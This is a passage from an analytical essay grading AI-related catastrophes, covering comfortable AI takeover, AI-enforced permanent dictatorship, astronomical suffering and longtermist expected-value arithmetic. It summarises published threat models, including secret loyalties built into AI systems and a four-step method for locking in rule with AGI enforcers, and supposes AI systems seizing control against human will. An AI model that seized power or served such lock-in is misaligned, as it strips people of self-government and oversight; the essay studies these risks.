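One dispute is over how bad it would be if AI systems left humans the Solar System and took everything else that a civilisation starting here could reach, perhaps 4 billion galaxies. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so there could be enough for everyone. But this could still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humans would have lost nearly everything they might have had. One participant thought it absurd to put this in the same category as everyone dying violently, since most people judge the future against what they have now. Another replied that humanity is the only intelligent civilisation we know of, has a real prospect of using those galaxies, and has no reason to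 give them up.

A third objection was that humans might never have left Earth anyway, because of the expense or because debris in orbit trapped them. This is a good reason to measure the loss against the future we could expect, as the formula with F does, rather than the best one imaginable.

Grading by degree avoids having to decide what "doom" means. The table assumes that each arrangement is permanent.

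| Degree | Resources left to humans | Decisions left to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Most of what they could have reached | Nearly all, though AI systems might forbid a few things, such as building certain weapons |
| Moderate | A substantial minority | Full self-government in their own territory, with no say elsewhere |
| Strong | A tiny share, such as the Solar System | Local affairs, within limits that AI systems set |
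| Complete | Whatever AI systems choose to provide | Private life at most |

How many resources humans have and how much they decide for themselves need separate grades, because humans could have one without the other. They might receive a thousand galaxies in which AI systems could overrule them on everything, or they might govern Earth without interference and own nothing beyond it. A larger share of resources also doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome, since a small free civilisation could be worth more than a large one under supervision.

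*Levels of Doom* sets a more demanding standard for avoiding disempowerment. Humans who want to grow into far more capable beings must have the resources and freedom to do so, with no fixed ceiling on how much they can eventually matter. The condition about the ceiling is useful for grading outcomes, though the requirement as a whole may seem odd to people who don't want to change in this way. An arrangement that lets humans gain influence over time is less severe than one that fixes their share forever, even if they start with the same share in both.

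As described, case 5 could be strong or complete. In the strong version, people still elect a council that runs their schools and cities.

### Is case 5 nearly as bad as extinction?

One argument for treating the permanent loss of self-determination as a serious harm is that most of the future's value may depend on human choice. Boudreaux calls agency the capacity that lets us "set and pursue every other value that we care about", so people who lose it can no longer protect the rest. They also lose the chance to correct moral mistakes. If benevolent machines had taken over in 1700 and kept human society as they found it, slavery might still be legal. Bales similarly argues that even if life under AI control were not grim, humanity could miss out on far better futures.

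This argument is about consequences, so it depends on what the AI systems do with the world. If they fill the galaxies with something worthless, the loss could be nearly total, however pleasant life is for the humans who remain.

The second argument is that self-rule matters in itself. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats the loss of autonomy as an existential risk because it would make humans more like slaves, who live under someone else's control. The paper draws on an old idea of freedom, that a free person isn't subject to another's arbitrary power. Modern defenders of this idea, such as the philosopher Philip Pettit, say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time. Humans in case 5 would be in the same position.

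The comparison with slavery only partly fits. A slave has lost control of their own life, whereas people in case 5 might choose their work, friends and beliefs more freely than most people can today. But they have certainly lost the ability to govern themselves together. Someone who cares mainly about directing their own life may think this a modest loss, at least while the AI systems leave private life alone, though nobody could make the systems continue to do so.

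### Or is it far better?

On the other hand, extinction would kill some 8 billion people and prevent any future generations from being born, whereas in case 5 those people live and their descendants might live well for as long as the Sun keeps Earth habitable. That is an enormous amount of good by any ordinary standard, even if it is small compared with what a civilisation spread over many galaxies might achieve.

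The rulers' values might also be good. One defence of a peaceful loss of power compares humans with the European aristocracy, whose influence shrank as industry grew. Few people now regret this, and many aristocrats became richer. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because aristocrats kept the vote and legal protection in countries run by other humans with similar needs. Their decline was also welcome largely because other people gained a say.

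That last point could count in favour of the AI systems if they have interests of their own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who questions whether having control is always good, because control over oneself usually is but control over other people amounts to slavery. If some AI systems were conscious beings with lives that matter, permanent human control over them could be a serious wrong. That wouldn't mean they should rule us, since the two sides could share power. Humans in case 5 never got the chance to offer that.

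AI systems that seized the world against the will of humans evidently didn't think human consent very important, which makes it less likely that they have good values in other respects. The fact that they keep everyone comfortable makes it more likely. An assessor would have to judge whether the comfort comes from real concern or from a weak preference that might fade, and someone living in case 5 could find it hard to tell.

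Case 4 is worse than case 5 for most purposes, though the comparison below doesn't show how much worse. Humans stop shaping the future in both cases, so whatever is lost for that reason is lost in both. If the AI systems would also do the same with the rest of the universe, the only difference is that case 5 includes billions of comfortable human lives. Case 5 can therefore be almost as bad as extinction but not worse, unless someone believes that a comfortable life without self-rule is worse than no life at all. Few people seem to believe that about the many humans who have lived under kings they didn't choose.

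### Three losses to record separately

Much of the disagreement about case 5 comes from running together three different things, and a scale should give each its own entry.

| | Case 4: takeover and extinction | Case 5: comfortable takeover | Comfortable world reached gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to people now alive | About 8 billion deaths | Small in comfort, larger for those who want a say in the future | The same, though people may not notice it |
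| Loss of future value | Depends on what succeeds humanity | Anything from slight to nearly total | Anything from slight to nearly total |
| Wrong of rule without consent | AI systems kill people as well as overruling them | Clear, because AI systems seized control | Disputed |

The first row depends partly on whether a loss can harm people who never feel it. If only their experiences count, the living lose nothing in a world where everyone is content. If their wishes count too, an assessor has to consider whether people would object if they understood their situation, as many presumably would.

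The route matters most in the third row. In the gradual case, people may have agreed to each step, by buying the cheaper service or voting for the more efficient ministry, without agreeing to the outcome. Even a fully informed vote to hand over control would give the consent only of the people who took part. Every generation inherits laws it didn't choose, but until now each has been able to change them. People born after a permanent handover could not, so their grandparents' consent does little to excuse it.

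## Grading lasting dystopias and outcomes worse than extinction

In case 6, a dictatorship uses AI to enforce its rule over the whole world, permanently. Only a few humans still decide the future. Everyone else has as little say as the people in case 5, the comfortable takeover, and the rulers may treat them far worse. Case 6 may be what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, depending on how long the regime lasts and how bad life is under it. Life could even be so bad that extinction would have been better, so the scale needs grades worse than extinction.

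### Three kinds of dystopia

Ord sorts dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them: nobody, a few people, or most.

An *undesired* dystopia, which nobody wants, could grow out of an arms race. Rival states might hand their weapons and research to AI systems and spend nearly everything they produce on staying ahead. Leaders and citizens would all prefer a truce, but nobody could verify one, and a state that disarmed alone would lose everything, so the race could go on for ever.

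Case 6 is an *enforced* dystopia, because a small group imposes it on everyone else.

A *desired* dystopia could be a society that depends on trillions of digital workers who suffer. AI tutors have taught its people since childhood that machines feel nothing, and the people vote at every election to keep the arrangement.

A desired dystopia, which most people in it approve of, is the hardest kind to recognise. In an enforced dystopia, an assessor can look for prisons, censors and people trying to escape. A desired one may have none of these, and an assessor who grew up there would probably approve of it too. It helps to ask whom "most people" leaves out (the digital workers have no vote) and whether anyone can hear and argue the opposite view. Neither check is decisive, since a society can debate freely and still be wrong. The label is also easy to abuse, because an assessor could apply it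 to any contented society whose values they dislike.

Case 6 might not stay in the enforced category. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that a future dictator's subjects would probably endorse the regime, because the dictator could design them to. Most new minds may be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A ruler who knows his subjects will never rebel doesn't need to watch them. On a scale that grades regimes by how many people object, this one would seem to improve as its control became complete.

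### Why dictatorships have ended

Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted less than 13 years. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before Vietnam drove them from power. Soviet rule lasted from 1917 to 1991, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of such regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession.

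In extracts from work in progress published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. He thinks much depends on succession. To outlive its founder, a regime needs successors as committed as he was. But while freer countries exist, it also has to keep up with them, which means letting its rising officials see how people live there, and this weakens their belief. According to a reader's comment in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan applies this to the Soviet Union, where the rulers after Stalin gradually lost their nerve, ending with Gorbachev. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

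Dictators also lose power through their own bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a theoretical paper on autocracy, describes a vicious circle in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but raises the stakes of losing power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Those who do know better can't stop him from making disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait.

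### How AI could remove these limits

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants who will obey them, and describes three ways around this. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and such coups could happen even in established democracies.

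Keeping power indefinitely is a separate problem. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address it in *AGI and Lock-in*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do practically all the mental work that people can. MacAskill's Forethought essay summarises the method they describe:

1. The rulers write a constitution, as complicated as they like, and train an AGI that understands it and has enforcing it as its goal.
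2. They give this AGI authority over the army, the police and the surveillance system. All other military and police machines obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or sabotage can destroy them all.
4. Working systems learn and change over time, so the rulers or their machines periodically reload the original and use it to check that the others still have the same goals.

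MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The constitution can stay in force after everyone who wrote it has died.

The rulers might not die either. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into software in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The table lists the forces that ended earlier regimes and a way each could fail.

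| What ends regimes | What AI might do for the rulers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Give one state enough of a lead to conquer or intimidate the rest | Rivals catch up, or defence turns out to be easier than attack |
| Resistance | Find organisers early, and supply police who never refuse orders | Dissidents use new technology to share information and organise |
| Succession | Extend the ruler's life, or enforce the ruler's wishes after death | Heirs or copies quarrel over what those wishes were |
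| Bad decisions | Supply advisers who are both loyal and competent | The ruler ignores them |
| Changing values | Shape what new people and AI systems want | The designs have effects that nobody intended |
| New inventions | Speed up research until little remains to discover | Progress never levels off |

If defence is easier than attack, no state can conquer the others, which rules out case 6. But each regime could hold its own territory indefinitely, so part of humanity might still live under permanent dictatorship.

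All of this assumes that the rulers can build AI systems that reliably do what they want. If they try and fail, they may lose control to the AI systems and produce case 4 or case 5 instead. No one has observed an AI-run institution over even one human lifetime. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could lock in the shape of society for billions of years, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers a stable totalitarian world implausible because totalitarian states are rare. He thinks governments are more likely to become somewhat more authoritarian, and that this would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

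Measures against other disasters could also make case 6 more likely. Martin describes surveillance that governments need in order to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, but that then spreads to other purposes. Caplan warns in Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. Someone comparing safety policies needs case 6 on the same scale as the pandemic in case 2, because a policy that makes one less likely may make the other more likely.

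*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run future before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Change need not be impossible, so the definition includes rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill regards them as a central example. Lock-in need not be bad either, since two countries could use it to bind themselves to a treaty that both want.

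### How long would the regime last?

Let h be the chance that the regime ends in any given year. If h never changes, the regime lasts 1/h years on average, and its chance of lasting at least T years is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance of ending (h) | Expected duration (1/h) | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | Practically nil |
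| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | Practically nil |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

To decide whether such a regime is an existential catastrophe, an assessor has to compare how long it lasts with the length of the future it displaces. Suppose humanity could otherwise expect a million years, all equally valuable, and that years under the regime are worth nothing. If h is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 100 years, or 0.01 per cent of the future, which is a bounded harm, however terrible. If h is one in a million, the expected loss is about 632,000 years, or 63 per cent. That passes Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe at her lower threshold of 50 per cent, but not at 90 per cent.

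The conclusion changes if humanity could otherwise expect a much longer future, such as a billion years, because a regime with an h of one in a million would take up only about 0.1 per cent of it. In general, the expected loss exceeds half of the future when h multiplied by the length of the future in years is below about 1.6, and exceeds 90 per cent when that product is below about 0.2.

Measuring humanity's potential by the galaxies it could reach gives an even smaller loss. Ord notes that the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of those galaxies out of reach each year. A tyranny that lasted a million years and then gave way to a free society would therefore reduce the total by about 0.02 per cent. Some 40,000 generations would have lived under it, and what they endured would still count as a direct loss.

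The arithmetic assumes that humanity regains its earlier prospects when the regime ends. But a dictatorship may give way to another dictatorship, or to extinction, so h should include only endings that restore those prospects. If h is 1 per cent when all endings are counted, but half of them bring in a similar regime, the figure to use is 0.5 per cent.

### Where could a value for h come from?

The German and Soviet regimes lasted about 12 and 74 years, which suggests an h of roughly 1 to 8 per cent for regimes that depend on human followers. No historical record could establish an h of one in a million. Even a century of survival by an AI-run regime would be good evidence only against an h above about 3 per cent. Support for a much lower figure would have to come from understanding how the regime enforces its rule and what could still defeat it.

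An assessor who isn't sure which kind of regime they face should average the chances of survival, not the values of h, the annual chance that the regime ends. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that h is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The average h is about 0.9 per cent, which would give the regime roughly a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The correct figure is about 10 per cent, because the durable kind would almost certainly last that long.

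A constant h may also be wrong in principle. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If they have a 95 per cent chance of getting through each stage, their chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, is 60 per cent. If the yearly risk instead stayed at its first-decade level of about 0.5 per cent, their chance of lasting that long would be practically nil. Early weakness is therefore poor evidence that a regime is temporary, and an assessor should ask whether its hold is tightening.

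Forecasts of lasting totalitarianism depend heavily on the duration they specify. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. A regime with a 0.07 per cent chance of ending each year would have an even chance of lasting that long, but could still end well before humanity had used much of its future. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of "stable totalitarianism" below 1 per cent, but it means a regime that lasts many millennia or for ever, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

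### How bad would life be?

A permanent dictatorship isn't necessarily a dystopia. Its rulers might take away self-government but keep people healthy, rich and free in their private lives, leaving them much of what makes life worth living.

History gives some reason to expect worse. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) observes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, although they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. The rest was mostly meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that AI had made secure would need less terror to protect itself, but nobody could make it stop using terror. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They would also never have to listen to an argument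 against their own morality.

If the regime is permanent and its future is worth a share q of the one humanity would otherwise have had, the loss in case 6 is

loss = direct loss + (1 − q) × F

where F is, as before, the expected value of humanity's future. A decent but unfree world might have a q of 0.5. When q is 0, the regime loses as much of the future as extinction would if nothing came after humans. Negative values of q are possible too, and then the loss is greater than F. A future with a q of −2, for example, loses three times what an empty one does.

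### Risks of astronomical suffering

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, study suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Suffering on this scale is conceivable because a civilisation that settled space could contain far more minds than Earth ever has, many of them perhaps running as software.

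An s-risk is not the same as a future worse than extinction. A future of 10 quadrillion lives, 99.9 per cent of them excellent and 0.1 per cent wretched, would contain 10 trillion wretched lives. That is about 85 times the number of humans ever born, so this future could well count as an s-risk, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe. Conversely, a small population that survives in misery for a century and then dies out might be worse than nothing, but the suffering would not be astronomical.

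Tobias Baumann's *A Typology of S-risks* distinguishes suffering that an agent causes on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of something else, and suffering that nobody causes, such as that of wild animals on other planets. Cruelty is the plainest form of deliberate harm. MacAskill mentions a dictator who has enemies tortured for entertainment, and such a ruler could keep himself and his victims alive as software. An ideology could lead to deliberate suffering on a larger scale. In Martin's "Hell on Earth" scenario, AI makes political and religious radicalisation extremely effective, doctrines that glorify suffering spread best, and human values change permanently.

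Conflict could lead to deliberate suffering even if nobody enjoyed it. For example, one powerful AI system might care about the welfare of digital minds, and a rival might threaten to create a billion of them and torment them unless the first system gives up some territory. The first system has bound itself never to give in to threats, in order to discourage them. The rival has bound itself to carry out every threat, in order to make its threats credible. If each made its commitment before learning of the other's, the torment goes ahead, though both would have preferred a deal. AI systems might be better than humans at making binding commitments, which would help them keep agreements as well as carry out threats.

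Suffering caused as a side effect could have far more victims. People already kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on factory farms, though hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses how a very capable AI system might create sentient programs as components of larger ones, or simulate suffering creatures to study them. Its designers might never ask whether those programs felt anything. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of "digital totalitarianism", in which a state denies protection to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and uses them for its own ends. The state's human citizens could be happy, so an assessor who looked only at them would miss nearly all of the harm.

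### What is the zero point?

Zero on the scale is a future in which nobody exists to experience anything. A future is worse than that if the bad in it outweighs the good. Althaus and Gloor split this judgement into a question of fact and a question of ethics: how much happiness the future will contain for each unit of suffering, and how much happiness it takes to make up for one unit. If H is the total happiness, S the total suffering and N the answer to the ethical question,

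value = H − N × S

and the future is worse than nothing whenever H/S is less than N. The table applies this to three invented versions of case 6, with the amounts in arbitrary units.

| Version of case 6 | H | S | Value if N = 1 | Value if N = 3 | Value if N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfree, but most people live well | 90 | 10 | +80 | +60 | −10 |
| Large prison camps and widespread fear | 60 | 40 | +20 | −60 | −340 |
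| Contented humans, suffering digital workers | 50 | 200 | −150 | −550 | −1,950 |

The prison-camp version is better than extinction if N is 1 and much worse if N is 3, although the camps are the same in both cases. The digital-worker version is worse than extinction at all three values of N, but only if the workers are conscious. If they feel nothing, its suffering column includes only what the humans endure.

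Happiness and suffering have no common unit, so setting N at 1 is not a neutral choice. One way to fix a unit is to ask what people would accept for themselves. Someone who would refuse a week of severe torture in exchange for an extra year of happy life treats each day of torture as more than 52 times as bad as a happy day is good. People's answers differ widely, and the same person may answer differently during the torture than before it. Some hold that no amount of happiness for others can make up for the worst suffering, a view that would drastically change the whole ranking.

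It's also hard to say when a single life falls below zero. Most people in dreadful conditions want to go on living, but that doesn't prove their lives are good on balance. They may want to live because of their children, because they hope to be free one day, or because dying frightens them. Thinking a life worth continuing is also different from thinking it would have been right to create it. So even if the prisoners in a camp want to live, it doesn't follow that the camp is better than an empty future.

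Human extinction may not score exactly zero either, because it might not leave the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. A lasting dystopia would keep them out of whatever space it occupied. Comparing dystopia with extinction therefore partly means comparing it with an unknown replacement, which could be better or worse.

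### Are these outcomes too unlikely to matter?

Critics of s-risk research often doubt that anyone would bother to produce so much suffering. Few people are sadists. A ruler who wants work done would get more from machines that feel nothing than from miserable slaves, and tormenting billions of minds takes energy and hardware that could go to something useful.

This argument works well against scenarios in which self-interested rulers keep a suffering population for no purpose. It is weaker when suffering is the purpose, as with spite and threats, because an agent with the resources of many star systems could waste a tiny share of them with little loss. When suffering is a side effect, the argument works only if suffering turns out to be useless to the systems that feel it. Pain teaches animals to avoid injury, and nobody knows whether the most efficient digital workers would need anything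 like it.

Sotala and Gloor say superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them, since an AI system that aimed to reduce suffering could stop others from creating it. Whether more capable AI makes s-risks more or less likely therefore depends on the system's goals. Historical frequencies can't settle how likely such futures are. Martin rates the plausibility and severity of his other categories but puts only question marks beside the one that includes suffering conscious AI, partly because its severity depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness.

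The scale should have levels below zero for outcomes worse than extinction, even without good probabilities for them. A scale that ends at extinction has to give the same grade to an empty universe and to one full of torture. Graders should also record H and S separately, with the evidence for each, and state the N used in any total so that readers with a different N can recalculate it.

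## Estimating how much future could be lost

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. Researchers have since tested this expectation in experiments. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If some people survive and rebuild, almost all of human history may still be ahead.

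Parfit's two wars resemble cases 3 and 4, so the formula for incomplete permanence can test his claim. Here F is the expected future, counted in lives, and R is the chance of recovery. Going from peace to 99 per cent loses about 7.9 billion lives plus (1 − R) × F. Going from 99 to 100 per cent loses the last 80 million lives plus R × F. If R is 0.5 or less, the first step is the greater loss, however large F is. If R is 0.9, the final step is the greater loss once F exceeds about 10 billion lives, and it approaches nine times the first as F grows. Parfit's ranking therefore requires only a good chance of recovery and an expected future of about one more century of people.

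### How many lives could the future hold?

Bostrom's most cautious estimate, from 2013, is 10¹⁸ years of future life (a 1 followed by 18 zeros), or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. He assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If people settled all the space they could reach, he puts the total at 10³⁴ years or more. He raises that to at least 10⁵⁴ years if most future minds ran on computers, which might get far more thought out of a star's energy than brains can.

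Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many lives we should expect, whereas the figures above describe how many there is room for. For a humanity that never leaves Earth, he starts from the natural extinction rate. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years and other mammal species typically last one to ten million, so he estimates that we have a million more. At 11 billion lives a century, close to the United Nations projection for 2100, that gives about 10¹⁴ lives, or a thousand times as many as have been lived so far.

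The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth. Newberry multiplies Earth's population by that factor to estimate 20 quintillion lives a century for a fully settled Solar System. For simplicity, he assumes the settlement is equally likely to last any length of time between one million and five billion years, so he uses the midpoint.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's work for six scenarios. In the "digital" scenarios, conscious minds can run on computers.

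| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The entries are rough. The 10⁸ centuries given for the Solar System is about twice the time left before the Sun starts to swell, and four times the figure in Newberry's text. But an error of that size hardly matters when neighbouring rows differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

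The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that has any real probability. A 50 per cent chance that humanity has no future only halves the total, while a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² lives. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Paper Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the Milky Way scenario would be enough to reach that minimum. Choosing between these totals therefore mostly means choosing a probability for galactic settlement, with very little evidence to go on.

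Bostrom uses his cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives to argue that tiny reductions in existential risk are extremely valuable. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, and at that price saving 100 million lives would cost $400 billion. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity gets the whole billion years if it avoids this one catastrophe.

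### What if the danger never ends?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad drops that assumption, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and in each one humanity runs the same risk, r, of dying out. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

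v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The table applies this, assuming 10 billion lives a century. If R is 0.9, the last column shows how many times larger Parfit's gap between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is than the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war.

| Risk per century (r) | Value of the future | Expected future lives | Ratio of Parfit's gaps |
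|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 40 billion | 3.0 |
| 1% | 99v | 990 billion | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 999v | About 10 trillion | 8.9 |
| One in a million | About a million v | 10¹⁶ | 9.0 |

Longtermists often put the risk for this century near the top row of the table, and Ord estimates it at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, and extinction would prevent tens of billions of future lives instead of 10¹⁶. Parfit would still be right that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

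Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

For example, halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the future after survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v, or half of one century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only one point, but the future is then worth 50v, so the gain is the same. When the risk is higher, halving it adds more to the chance of survival, but the future is worth proportionally less, so the two effects cancel exactly.

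At 10 billion lives a century, half a century's value is still 5 billion lives, so extinction risk remains important under the model. But the model removes the case for spending heavily on tiny reductions in that risk, because removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a hundredth of a life.

The value of an action, f × v, is also different from the severity of an outcome. The severity of case 4 depends on the expected future that extinction destroys, v(1 − r)/r. This quantity falls as r rises, so people who expect many other disasters should grade extinction as less severe, even though they think it more likely. Someone choosing between safety projects also needs to know how much each would change the probabilities.

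Thorstad also lets later centuries be worth more than earlier ones. If value rises in proportion to the number of centuries, a 10 per cent cut in a risk of 20 per cent is worth 0.5v, up from 0.1v. If value rises with the cube of that number, as it might while settlers spread through space in all directions, the same cut is worth 60.5v. Growth adds far more to the value of cutting risk when risk is already low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, cubic growth makes a 10 per cent cut worth about 75 million v.

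### Three charges against the large numbers

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists have inflated their figures by many orders of magnitude. He says one mistake is confusing cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a long period, with the risk in a single century. In Bostrom's example, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for a billion years (10 million centuries) requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than longtermists' estimates for this century.

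The simple model can be used to test Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. With a billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth 5 billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives. The same cut is worth 100 million lives only if later risk is about one in 10 million a century. Bostrom's claim therefore depends on the distant future being very safe, although his wording makes it seem to be about a small change today.

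The charge of ignoring background risk is that some estimates of the value of removing one danger leave out the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk for only one century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities spend about $100 for each year of life saved.

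These figures depend on the background risk. If that risk is 1 per cent a century, the cost stays at $18 to $50 if the reduction is permanent and becomes $1,800 to $5,000 if it lasts one century. In case 4, the takeover destroys less of the future if a pandemic or nuclear war would probably have ended humanity within a few centuries anyway.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists assume humanity will grow to fill all the room it has. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, and in most rich countries the average is well below the roughly two needed to keep the population steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On their projection, the number of lives lost to extinction, including people who would never be born, would be about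 four times the number of deaths. Famines and wars in the coming decades could then come within a factor of ten or a hundred of extinction in importance, if they permanently changed how many people were born.

Demographers can't know what parents will want in the year 2500, so this projection is less certain than its arithmetic makes it look. Thorstad also invites readers to be uncertain about it. He points out that digital minds might differ from humans here, because their makers could program them to multiply. Much of the dispute over the size of the future is therefore about whether conscious software is possible and whether anyone would want to create it.

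### Could the danger pass?

The main reply to Thorstad is that r won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Ord thinks humanity is in one now. If we get through it, risk might fall to a very low level and stay there, which would make the present century unusually important.

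People have proposed several reasons to expect risk to fall sharply. Humanity might grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how wisdom could reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Richer societies might spend more on safety, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that the worst dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that each country would prefer that others pay for safety. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. Settlement would help less against a hostile AI system, which, having conquered Earth, would probably attack a small Mars colony too.

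Some also propose that existential risk will fall because of aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what humans intend. A very capable aligned system might detect engineered diseases before they spread, deflect asteroids and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. *High risk, low reward* mentions the idea in a footnote but leaves it unanswered because it raises too many other questions about AI. This is a large omission for a scale of AI harms, since AI may be both the greatest danger and the most likely means of reducing existential risk.

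For the reply to work, the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards has to be very low. If the risk is r for N centuries and much lower after that, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

where S is the value of a future that begins in safety. Most of the gain comes from the second term, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. The table shows Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut when r is 20 per cent.

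| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
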